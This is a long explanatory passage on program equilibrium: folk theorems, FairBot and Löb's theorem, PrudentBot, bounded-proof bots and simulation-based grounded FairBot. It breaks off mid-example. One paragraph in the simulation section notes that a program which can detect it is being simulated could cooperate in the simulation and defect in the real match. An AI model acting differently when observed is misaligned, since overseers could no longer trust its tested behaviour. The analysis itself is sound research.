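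The theorem allows very unequal agreements. Suppose Column always cooperates and Row defects with probability *q*. Row averages 2(1 − *q*) + 3*q* = 2 + *q*, and Column averages 2(1 − *q*) − *q* = 2 − 3*q*. If Column submits a different program, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 0. The agreement is therefore an equilibrium as long as 2 − 3*q* is at least 0, which holds for any *q* up to 2/3. At that limit Row averages about 2.67 and Column averages 0.

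At *q* = 1/2, Row averages 2.5 and Column 0.5, the same as in the repeated game where Row cooperated only in every other round. Players in that game could sustain these averages only if they were patient. Programs can sustain them in a single round between players who will never meet again, because the punishment is written into the submitted programs. The theorem doesn't determine which of the many equilibria the players will reach, a problem that arises again with threats and first movers.

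### Agreements that depend on a shared coin

Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, this excludes nothing, because the effects of the two players' actions simply add, and independent randomising can produce any average of the four cells. In other games it can exclude the best agreements. Kalai and colleagues give this example:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
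|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is dominant and guarantees a player at least 2. If each player independently fights with probability *x*, each averages 2*x*² + 10*x*(1 − *x*). This average peaks at 3⅛, when *x* is 5/8. The players would average 5 each if they tossed one coin to decide who fights. They can't achieve this by randomising separately, because sometimes both will fight and sometimes both will relinquish.

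Kalai and colleagues replace programs with *conditional commitment devices*. A device is anything that picks its owner's action based on the other player's device. Lawyers in a divorce are one example. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive otherwise. If the divorce has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as anything else a spouse can do, and two flexible lawyers cooperate. Either spouse may also choose an action without a lawyer. The lawyers can't observe which action an unrepresented spouse has chosen, so nobody is forced to commit or to reveal their plans.

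Kalai and colleagues replace the coin toss with a *jointly controlled lottery*. Each player submits a plan, a fallback action, and a number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part. Suppose the plan has Row fight and Column relinquish if the result is below 1/2, and the reverse otherwise. If Row submits 0.7 and Column 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the result is 0.3, and Row fights. Neither player can change the odds alone. If Column picks a number at random, with every value equally likely, then every result is equally likely too, whatever Row submits.

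If the plans differ, both devices use their fallbacks. Each player draws a fallback from the mixed strategy that holds the other player to their minmax value, which in this game means fighting. A player who submits a different plan therefore gets at most 2 instead of 5.

The same construction works for every finite two-player game. A single set of devices can produce any average of the game's outcomes that gives each player at least their minmax value, including averages that need a shared lottery. This generally requires infinitely many devices, but a finite set is enough if the plans use only probabilities that are multiples of a fixed fraction, such as 1/100.

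The construction also requires players to hide their fallback actions in some games. Kalai and colleagues have the players make their random draws before they submit their devices. If a punishment works only when it is unpredictable, a device that could read the other's fallback action could avoid the punishment, so the set of permitted devices excludes any that could do this. Contracts can also depend on hidden choices. Two people who both want an indivisible item could each seal a 1 or a 2 in an envelope, under a contract that gives the item to one of them if the numbers match and to the other if they don't. Kalai and colleagues suggest that cryptography could replace the envelopes. Each person would openly submit a large number that is the product of two or three primes, and the contract would compare how many prime factors the numbers have. In practice, only the person who built a number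 could tell how many it has, and they could easily prove it afterwards.

### The case for modelling the programs

People often make conditional promises. Retailers promise to match competitors' prices, and a contract binds each side only if the other signs it too. But a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't choose "I will cooperate if you will", because the only actions are to cooperate or defect. Tennenholtz argues that programs give such promises a precise meaning. In the program game, a player can choose the promise by submitting a program that expresses it, and its consequences follow from running the code.

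In *49*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Filan interviews Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who has written several papers on program equilibrium. Oesterheld calls program games "quite a literal direct model" of how parties could interact through AI systems. He imagines a charity that uses such a system to decide how much to give to other charities, and publishes the source code. Another charity's system could take that code as input when making its own decisions. If the two systems read each other, a model that leaves this out is wrong, because it assigns each charity an action when the charity has actually submitted a rule for choosing one. Oesterheld adds that a charity could also keep its code secret, in which case the program game would not apply.

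The theory requires little else. The players can be entirely selfish, and they don't need to meet again or be confident that the other is rational. Howard describes his approach as assuming that players know each other's algorithms, instead of assuming that they know each other to be rational. This makes some predictions easier. CliqueBot only has to compare two texts, while Ben, in the tree from the previous section, had to work out what a rational Ann would do at her last move.

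### The same promise in different words

Comparing texts is also CliqueBot's main weakness. Suppose Row writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate; otherwise defect", and Column writes "if the programs are different, defect; otherwise cooperate". Both players had the same intention, but the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 0. Howard noticed that a few extra spaces in one line would have the same effect. A population of such programs would split into groups that cooperate internally and defect against everyone else, even though the differences between the groups are tiny.

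The problem is less serious if the players can talk first, because they can agree on a program text and both submit it. But Oesterheld points out that people may write their programs independently and at different times, and that programs that do more than play one simple game are hard to coordinate without explicit discussion.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a failed match only returns the players to mutual defection, but it can do more damage in other games. Suppose the two bakers from the previous section submit programs of the kind used in Tennenholtz's proof, intending to share the market and get 2 each. Entrant's program punishes Incumbent by entering, and Incumbent's program punishes Entrant by fighting. If one program contains a stray space, the programs don't match and both carry out their punishments. Entrant enters, Incumbent fights, and both get −1. Without programs, they would have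 got 2 each by backward induction.

A natural remedy is to compare what the programs do instead of how they are written. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, consider a program that cooperates if the opponent's text has the same meaning as its own. They reject it as unrealistic, because no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Even a perfect test of equivalence might not help. Filan notes in the interview that Row's program and Column's reworded version behave differently, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's.

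A looser test of the text can be exploited. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament, held around 2014, in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He thinks the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway. As Howard had put it, a program needs to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without becoming exploitable. Nakayama extended Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well as exact copies. Instead of comparing texts, later programs either try to prove that the opponent will cooperate or run its code to find out.

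## Cooperation by proof

A program that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate still has to read the opponent's code. But its decision depends on what that code does rather than how it is written.

### FairBot

A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules of inference, precise enough for a computer to check whether a text is a valid proof. Most programs of this kind use *Peano Arithmetic* (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. In PA, a claim about what a program returns becomes a claim about numbers, because each program is represented by its Gödel number.

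FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. The proof is easy when the opponent is CooperateBot, because its code returns C for every input. There is no such proof for DefectBot, so FairBot and DefectBot both defect.

FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This assumes only that PA is *sound*, meaning everything it proves is true. If FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that the opponent cooperates, and therefore the opponent does. The argument doesn't depend on how the opponent works, so it covers even programs written to fool FairBot. A program that decides by looking for a particular word in the opponent's code can be exploited.

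With the payoffs from the first section, a player can get 3 only by defecting against a cooperator. No program can do that to FairBot, so 2 is the most any program can get against it. If two FairBots cooperate, neither owner can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. But it isn't obvious that they do cooperate.

### The apparent circle

Row's FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof that Column's FairBot cooperates, and vice versa. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, because each program would have found a correct proof that the other cooperates. Mutual defection also looks consistent, because there would have been no such proof to find.

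Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict what a version of FairBot with a limited search would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect. Their usual reason was that Row's program would have to prove that Column's program proves that Row's program proves something, and so on without end.

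Both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives his proof, which uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Write ⊢ *P* for "PA proves *P*" and □*P* for the statement "there is a proof of *P* in PA". Proofs are texts and numbers can encode texts, so □*P* is itself a statement about numbers, and PA can reason about it. Löb's theorem is:

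If ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then ⊢ *P*.

In words, if PA can prove "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true", then PA can prove *P* itself. PA's proofs are reliable, so the quoted statement is true for every *P*, but PA usually can't prove it. If PA could prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", the theorem would imply that PA proves 0 = 1.

Critch and colleagues mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. The patient knows this, and can conclude by Löb's theorem that the cure will work. FairBot's cooperation is similar, but depends on proof instead of belief.

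Let *A* be the statement that Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's, and *B* the statement that Column's cooperates with Row's. The two programs may have different source code.

1. ⊢ □*A* → *B*, because Column's program cooperates if there is a proof that Row's does.
2. ⊢ □*B* → *A*, for the same reason with the players exchanged.
3. ⊢ □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*), because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
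4. ⊢ □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), by the first three lines.
5. ⊢ *A* and *B*, by Löb's theorem.

Both programs therefore have the proof they are looking for.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how PA avoids the endless regress. It uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate." If *E* stands for "both programs cooperate", then Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → *E*.

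1. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. PA can check that proof, so it can also prove □Ψ. Since Ψ states that □Ψ implies *E*, PA can then prove *E*. Thus □Ψ → □*E*.
2. The code of the two programs gives □*E* → *E*, so □Ψ → *E*.
3. That is exactly what Ψ states, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true, and by step 2 so is *E*.

No such argument leads to defection, because it would need the statement "if there is a proof that the programs defect, then they defect", which doesn't follow from the code. FairBot searches only for a proof of cooperation and defects if there is none. To conclude from a proof of defection that there is no proof of cooperation, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

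Nothing in the derivation compares texts, so two FairBots cooperate even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems contain everything that the derivation needs. One could have an extra axiom that PA is consistent and the other an extra axiom that PA is inconsistent. (The second program then relies on a false axiom, so it loses its guarantee against exploitation.)

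### PrudentBot and the need for a stronger system

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a program called PrudentBot that takes the 3. PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

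PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, as it does for FairBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails the second condition and PrudentBot defects against it.

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom when, for example, its opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PrudentBot has to confirm that no such proof exists. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates. Confirming that there is no such proof therefore means proving that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, but PA+1 can prove PA's consistency in one line.

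Once FairBot has passed that test, only the first condition remains, so PrudentBot treats FairBot as another FairBot would, and the five-line derivation applies again. PA+1 can also prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so two PrudentBots cooperate with each other. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

The paper shows that some test like the one against DefectBot is necessary. If a program's actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's actions in their own match, and not on how the opponent treats some third program, it can't cooperate with FairBot unless it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

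### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a related result whose proof does not need the self-referential sentence Ψ:

If ⊢ □(□*P* → *P*) → *P*, then ⊢ *P*.

The proof takes five short steps.

1. ⊢ *P* → (□*P* → *P*), because if *P* is true, it is still true when something else is assumed.
2. ⊢ □*P* → □(□*P* → *P*), because PA can turn any proof of *P* into a proof of the weaker statement.
3. ⊢ □*P* → *P*, by step 2 and the lemma's assumption.
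4. ⊢ □(□*P* → *P*), because PA has just proved step 3.
5. ⊢ *P*, by step 4 and the assumption again.

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Andrew Critch applied the lemma to groups. Let *E* now mean that everyone in the group cooperates. Each member cooperates if it can prove □*E* → *E*, meaning that if everyone's cooperation is provable, then everyone cooperates. If □(□*E* → *E*) holds, then every member cooperates. This conditional is the assumption the lemma requires, so *E* follows. Critch estimates that these proofs are roughly three times as efficient, in length and complexity, as proofs that use Löb's theorem.

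The lemma might also work for agents that are never certain. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* explains that Löb's theorem fails if a high degree of belief replaces proof, and asks whether Payor's lemma survives the change. Its author worried that the result was too good to be true and asked readers to check the mathematics. In May 2026, the reference page *Payor's Lemma* on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion takes place, still described a probabilistic version as a possibility.

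### Whether there is only one FairBot

For two players, a version of Payor's idea is to cooperate if PA proves "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". This demand is equivalent to FairBot's, although it looks weaker because it requires a proof only of a conditional. If PA proves that the opponent cooperates, it also proves the conditional. Conversely, suppose PA proves the conditional. Then PA proves that this proof exists, and therefore that the program cooperates. The program's cooperation is now provable, and PA proves this too. Combined with the conditional, this gives a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates.

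LessWrong's *Open Source Game Theory* index includes *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, a July 2026 post by the pseudonymous transhumanist_atom_understander. A month later, in *Is there only one FairBot?*, the same writer asked more generally whether a program that considers only its own match, is unexploitable and cooperates with itself must be FairBot in another form.

A reader who worked on the problem with the AI model Claude replied that this is true only for the simplest programs, whose actions can depend on what PA can prove about the players' actions but not on what PA can prove about its own proofs. Up to logical equivalence, four such programs are unexploitable, and of these only FairBot cooperates with itself.

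A slightly more complex program breaks the pattern. It cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, the opponent then does cooperate, so the program is unexploitable. It also cooperates with itself, by Löb's theorem. But PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against this program, because PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to confirm that the program defects against DefectBot. PA+1, like PA, can't do that. The counterexample comes from a forum comment and hasn't been reviewed, but it is short enough to check by hand. It shows that a program can treat two others differently even when both are safe and fair.

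### Programs that stop searching

If PA contains no proof that the opponent cooperates, a search through all possible proofs never ends, so no computer could run FairBot as defined above. Critch and colleagues describe DupocBot, a version that could run in principle. It searches through all proofs of at most *k* characters, cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise.

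CupodBot is its mirror image. It searches for a proof that the opponent will defect, and cooperates unless it finds one. If proofs are limited to 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because even the obvious proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

In 2019 Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It resolves an objection that the limit seems to strengthen the case for expecting two DupocBots to defect, because an endless chain of proofs about proofs won't fit into *k* characters. Let *P*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and write □ₖ*P*(*k*) for "*P*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters". Suppose the formal system proves that □ₖ*P*(*k*) → *P*(*k*) for every *k* above some value. Then for every sufficiently large *k*, *P*(*k*) has a proof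 of at most *k* characters.

The theorem holds because the proof again relies on one self-referential sentence instead of an endless chain. The proof's length depends on *k* mainly because it has to mention *k*, which takes few characters. Even a billion has only ten digits. The limit *k* therefore grows much faster than the proof. If *P*(*k*) states that DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with itself, the theorem's condition follows directly from the code, so two DupocBots cooperate once *k* is large enough.

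The same theorem shows that two CupodBots defect against each other. A proof that CupodBot defects against itself would make it defect, so by the theorem such a proof exists. This is surprising because CupodBot seems the more cooperative of the two programs. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so it never defects against a program that cooperates with it, whereas DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

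Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could have the same problem. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If they reveal their inner workings to each other, each may become confident that the other will defect, and defect as a result. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt policies like DupocBot's before they reveal their inner workings. The comparison is only an analogy, since staff don't search for proofs.

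Another of their programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. For large *k*, two copies cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. They also cooperate with DupocBot. Cooperation is also possible with some randomness. A variant of DupocBot looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. When *k* is large, the probability that two copies of this variant both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, or 80% if *q* is 0.9.

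### DupocBot against CupodBot

This kind of reasoning is easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues define a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They present its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and give mutual cooperation as the answer, which Duclaux and colleagues prove is wrong. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", which would make DIMCID defect. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that DIMCID defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, once *k* is large enough.

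Critch and colleagues had also left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, though they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The programs are mirror images, but this doesn't guarantee that they do opposite things. Critch and colleagues pointed out that exchanging C and D in a program doesn't exchange them inside the formal system in which it searches for proofs, so one action might be easier to prove things about than the other.

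Duclaux and colleagues remove this obstacle with a formal system, *S*, that treats the two actions alike. *S* adds to PA two symbols, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

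The system also needs names for programs, because a plain code number contains no action symbols to exchange. Duclaux and colleagues name each program with a formula that builds its code number from the two action symbols. Exchanging the symbols in DupocBot's name gives CupodBot's name.

The match now takes three steps to solve.

1. Suppose that DupocBot plays *x* and CupodBot plays *y*. Exchange C and D everywhere. DupocBot turns into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, and each search succeeds or fails as before. The new CupodBot therefore plays the opposite of *x*.
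2. The new match is the original match with the players in each other's places, so CupodBot must also play *y*. Hence *y* is the opposite of *x*, and exactly one of the two programs cooperates.
3. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1 for every limit *k*. This answers the question for *S*, but the first step may fail in a system that treats the actions differently. The table gives the payoffs for large *k* among four of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study.

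| | Column: CooperateBot | Column: DefectBot | Column: DupocBot | Column: CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Row: DefectBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| **Row: CupodBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Duclaux and colleagues checked all their results in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. A small program at the core of Lean checks every step, so readers don't need to trust the agents, but they still need to check that the ten basic definitions mean what they should.

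About 96,000 of those lines prove a single fact, that *S* can verify each of its own proofs with a second proof whose length is limited by the length of the first. Critch had assumed that the second proof's length is at most proportional to the first's. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much weaker limit, in which it may grow as fast as the 16th power of the first's length. This is enough because the argument for cooperation only requires verifying proofs far shorter than *k*.

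### When a failed search is hard to prove

Duclaux and colleagues study 12 programs, which form 78 pairs counting each program paired with itself, and determine the outcome of 69 of them. Each of the other nine pairs involves DupocBot or CIMCIC and an opponent whose cooperation depends on a search failing.

One such opponent is CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Its search fails against DupocBot, so it cooperates. But to cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most *k* symbols that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of at most *k* symbols finds nothing.

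Some failed searches have no proof of their failure within the same limit. One example is the search run by a program that looks for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. Since *S* is sound, there is no such proof within the limit, so the program defects. A proof within the limit that this search fails would also prove that the program defects, which is what the program is searching for. The search would then succeed, so there can be no such proof of its failure.

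This argument shows that some failures can't be proved within the search's limit, but not which ones. For CupodTrollBot, the answer depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If DupocBot found its proof, *S* could prove in about *k* symbols that *S* contains no contradiction of up to about *k* symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of a proof ruling out contradictions of up to *n* symbols must grow at least as fast as some fixed positive power of *n*. Nobody knows whether about *n* symbols are enough. If they aren't, DupocBot defects and gets 3. If DupocBot finds the proof, both programs cooperate and get 2 each.

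PrudentBot has the same difficulty. Critch and colleagues had asked whether it has a version with limited search, and Duclaux and colleagues construct one. Like the original, it must prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which for an opponent like DupocBot means proving that a search fails. The original could use PA+1 for this, but the limited version's proof must fit within *k* symbols. If it does, PrudentBot and DupocBot cooperate with each other, as do two copies of PrudentBot; otherwise PrudentBot defects in both cases.

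### Whether such proofs are out of reach

A practical objection is that a real program could never find these proofs. DupocBot, as Critch and colleagues define it, tries every text in alphabetical order, so the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. An alphabet of 100 characters allows 10¹⁰⁰ texts of only 50 characters. Oesterheld has cited this search time as a reason to prefer simulation.

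Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If two DupocBots check the proof of their own cooperation first, both finish in a tiny fraction of a second. But someone must already have written that proof, and it is less likely to work the more the opponent differs from what its author expected. Critch and colleagues conjecture that DupocBot could run on an ordinary computer with a well-guided search, and list this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues consider the full search impractical, and prove what the programs would do instead of running them. For cooperation, they prove that some limit *k* is large enough, but not how large it has to be.

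Another version of the objection is that most programs are too complicated to prove anything about. DupocBot doesn't need a method that can predict every program, which Rice's theorem rules out. When it can't find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, it defects and gets at least 0. No opponent can therefore exploit it, whatever the limit, but it cooperates only when the opponent is simple enough. A program that always cooperates may still get −1 if its code is too tangled for DupocBot to find the proof. Critch and colleagues regard this as useful, since it rewards programmers for writing code whose cooperation is easy to verify. It also means that two programs written to cooperate may defect because neither can prove that the other will cooperate.

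A large system could help by putting its decision in a short, separate subroutine, much as Howard suggested for programs that compare texts. The opponent would then have to prove only what the subroutine returns and that nothing else in the system overrides it. Neural networks generally have no such subroutine. Critch and colleagues argue that the reasoner doesn't have to use formal logic, as long as it can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about how much effort each derivation takes. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities, but they prove their theorems only for programs that search for formal proofs. Duclaux and colleagues describe their programs as toys compared with large language models, and hope that research into how such models work internally will eventually reveal features that other agents can reason about.

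## Cooperation by simulation

It is hard to prove anything about a large neural network, but anyone with its weights can run it. A program could therefore predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code, with its own code as the input, and then copy that move.

Simulating the opponent and copying its move works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but two programs that do this simulate each other forever, because each run must wait for the one inside it to finish. Löb's theorem resolves a similar circularity for two FairBots, but a program that only runs code can't reach the result without finishing the simulation. A time limit doesn't help much either, because if the innermost run times out and defects, every run around it copies the defection.

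### A small chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that occasionally cooperates without looking at its opponent. Grounded FairBot follows this rule:

> With a small probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program as its input, and copy its action.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Each run draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates at once if the number is below 0.05. Row's move might come about like this:

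| Run | Program | Number drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row's | 0.62 | starts run 2 |
| 2 | Column's | 0.31 | starts run 3 |
| 3 | Row's | 0.88 | starts run 4 |
| 4 | Column's | 0.02 | cooperates |

Run 3 copies run 4, run 2 copies run 3, and run 1 copies run 2, so Row cooperates. Column's move comes from a separate chain of runs with different random numbers, which also ends in cooperation. Neither program contains an instruction to defect, so cooperation is the only action that either can copy.

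The chain can be long, but it ends with probability 1. Only one of the two programs needs the random exit for this, though the chain is then about twice as long on average as when both have it. When both have it, the chain has 1/ε runs on average, counting the first. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and fewer than 1% of chains have more than 100.

### Why the opponent should cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a player who cooperates with probability *p* averages 3*q* − *p* against someone who cooperates with probability *q*. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability *p*, grounded FairBot cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*. The opponent therefore averages

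3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 3ε + *p*(2 − 3ε)

With ε = 0.05, this is 0.15 for an opponent that always defects, about 1.08 for one that cooperates half the time, and 2 for one that always cooperates. The opponent's payoff rises with how often it cooperates as long as 2 − 3ε is positive. Full cooperation is thus a best reply whenever ε is at most 2/3, and two grounded FairBots are a program equilibrium. If ε is above 2/3, grounded FairBot cooperates so often without simulating the opponent that the opponent does better by defecting.

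The calculation assumes that the opponent's program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real match. The program receives the same input in both, so it normally cannot tell them apart. If it could, for instance by checking what had started it, it could cooperate in the simulation, defect in the match and get 3.

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a shortcut that fails for a related reason. A program could run its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperate if the opponent cooperates in that run. When the opponent is grounded FairBot, this takes only two nested runs. But an opponent can check whether it is facing a program that ignores its input, cooperate with such programs and defect against all others, including this one. Grounded FairBot avoids this problem because it runs the opponent against grounded FairBot itself, the program the opponent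 is facing.

### A repeated game inside one match

*Tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Oesterheld argues that grounded FairBot does much the same within a single match. The innermost run has nothing to copy, so it corresponds to the first round. Every other run responds to the one inside it as if to the previous round. The outermost run, the only one whose action counts, corresponds to the last round.

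The probability of another round, 1 − ε, takes the place of the discount factor *δ*, so the condition ε ≤ 2/3 is the same as *δ* ≥ 1/3, the threshold for cooperation under permanent retaliation. In the repeated game, cooperation broke down when the players knew which round was last, but here nothing in a run shows whether it is the real one or a simulation inside another run.

The same method turns other repeated-game strategies into programs for other two-player games. The strategy must specify an opening move, which the program plays with probability ε, and a response to each action the opponent might take in the simulation. The program inherits the strategy's strengths and weaknesses. For example, tit for tat loses to a permanent defector only in the first round, and grounded FairBot likewise loses to DefectBot only when it plays its opening move, so it averages −ε.

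These strategies can depend only on the opponent's last move. In his interview with Oesterheld on the AXRP podcast, Filan points out that this excludes "win-stay, lose-switch", under which a player repeats their last move if the other player cooperated and changes it if the other defected. That strategy also depends on the player's own last move.

A small ε limits the loss to defectors but makes the chain longer. At ε = 0.5 the average chain has only two runs, but grounded FairBot averages −0.5 against DefectBot, which averages 1.5. Filan finds it wasteful for two programs to simulate each other so many times when both are certain to cooperate. Oesterheld replies that a compiler could recognise such a pair and work out the result without doing every run. Long chains can also prevent cooperation. The forum post describes an opponent that would copy grounded FairBot's action but allows only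 one second for the simulation and defects if time runs out.

Like FairBot, grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. Oesterheld isn't sure that this is a mistake. Column might have picked a program at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot. The second program on the list runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result, the third runs its opponent against the second, and so on. If Row's program defects against CooperateBot, Row gains 1 whenever Column picks CooperateBot but loses 3 whenever Column picks the second program. Filan objects that most of the things an agent encounters, such as water bottles, aren't strategic. He would like a program to check whether its opponent would cooperate even if the program defected. But such a program would need two simulations, each of which might start two more.

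### Three players

The same difficulty arises when there are two opponents to simulate. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show that the number of runs can grow from level to level when three players submit grounded FairBots that each run both of the others. A run stops with probability ε and otherwise starts two more, so it starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. With ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, which gives an average of more than 600 runs ten levels down.

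Such a match will probably never end. Let *h* be the probability that a run finishes. It finishes if it cooperates at once or if both of the runs it starts finish, so

*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*²

When ε is below 1/2, the probability of finishing is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, this is about 5%. Raising ε to 1/2 would make the match certain to end, but each program would then cooperate half the time without running a simulation.

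Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a cooperator gives everyone 1, including themselves, and a defector keeps 2. If each program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies a randomly chosen opponent, a player who deviates by defecting with probability *q* causes each of the others to defect with probability *q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). On average, the player gains *q* from defecting and loses 2*q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) from the others' defections, so there is no net gain if ε is at most 1/3.

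This fails when the players need to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues give an example that amounts to a judge and two business partners. A partner who cooperates gives all three players 3, while a partner who defects keeps 8. The judge can only move 3 from one partner to the other. Defecting gains a partner 5, so to deter this, the other partner must defect in response, which costs the first partner 3, and the judge must take away another 3. But if the judge's program simulates only one partner and the result is defection, that result doesn't show whether the partner defected first or was responding to the other.

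### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence starts 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The count is three, so each program treats the match as the fourth round of a repeated game.

Each program then works out the three earlier rounds by running all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence. Removing the first three numbers leaves a sequence that starts with 0.02, so the count is zero and every program plays its opening move in the first round. Removing only the first two leaves a sequence that starts with 0.88 and 0.02, so the count is one and each program responds to the first round in the second. Removing only the first number gives the third round. Each program now has the full history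 and chooses its real move.

A simulated program always has a lower count than the program that runs it, so the nesting must end. The number of runs still grows exponentially, and the average running time is infinite if at least two programs have ε below 1/2. But most of the runs are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse results, three players with ε = 0.05 need only 57 distinct simulations on average.

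The programs can now respond to everything that happened in earlier rounds, so the judge knows who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. If the players could achieve a combination of payoffs on average using a shared lottery, and it gives each of them strictly more than their minmax value, then some program equilibrium produces it when ε is small enough. This includes the payoffs from tossing one coin to decide who fights, which Tennenholtz's programs could not produce because they randomised separately. A player might try to use private random numbers, so the simulations flag any program that does this and the others can punish it.

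*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a centralised version of the idea, in which a device shows all the players a simulation of their own game. The simulated players usually have such a device too. Cooper and colleagues achieve roughly the same effect without a central device.

### What simulation can't reach alone

If there is no shared sequence, each program can draw its own and use it for all its simulations. The match still ends, but the programs can no longer reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

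Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. Each pirate cooperates, defects or hires a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
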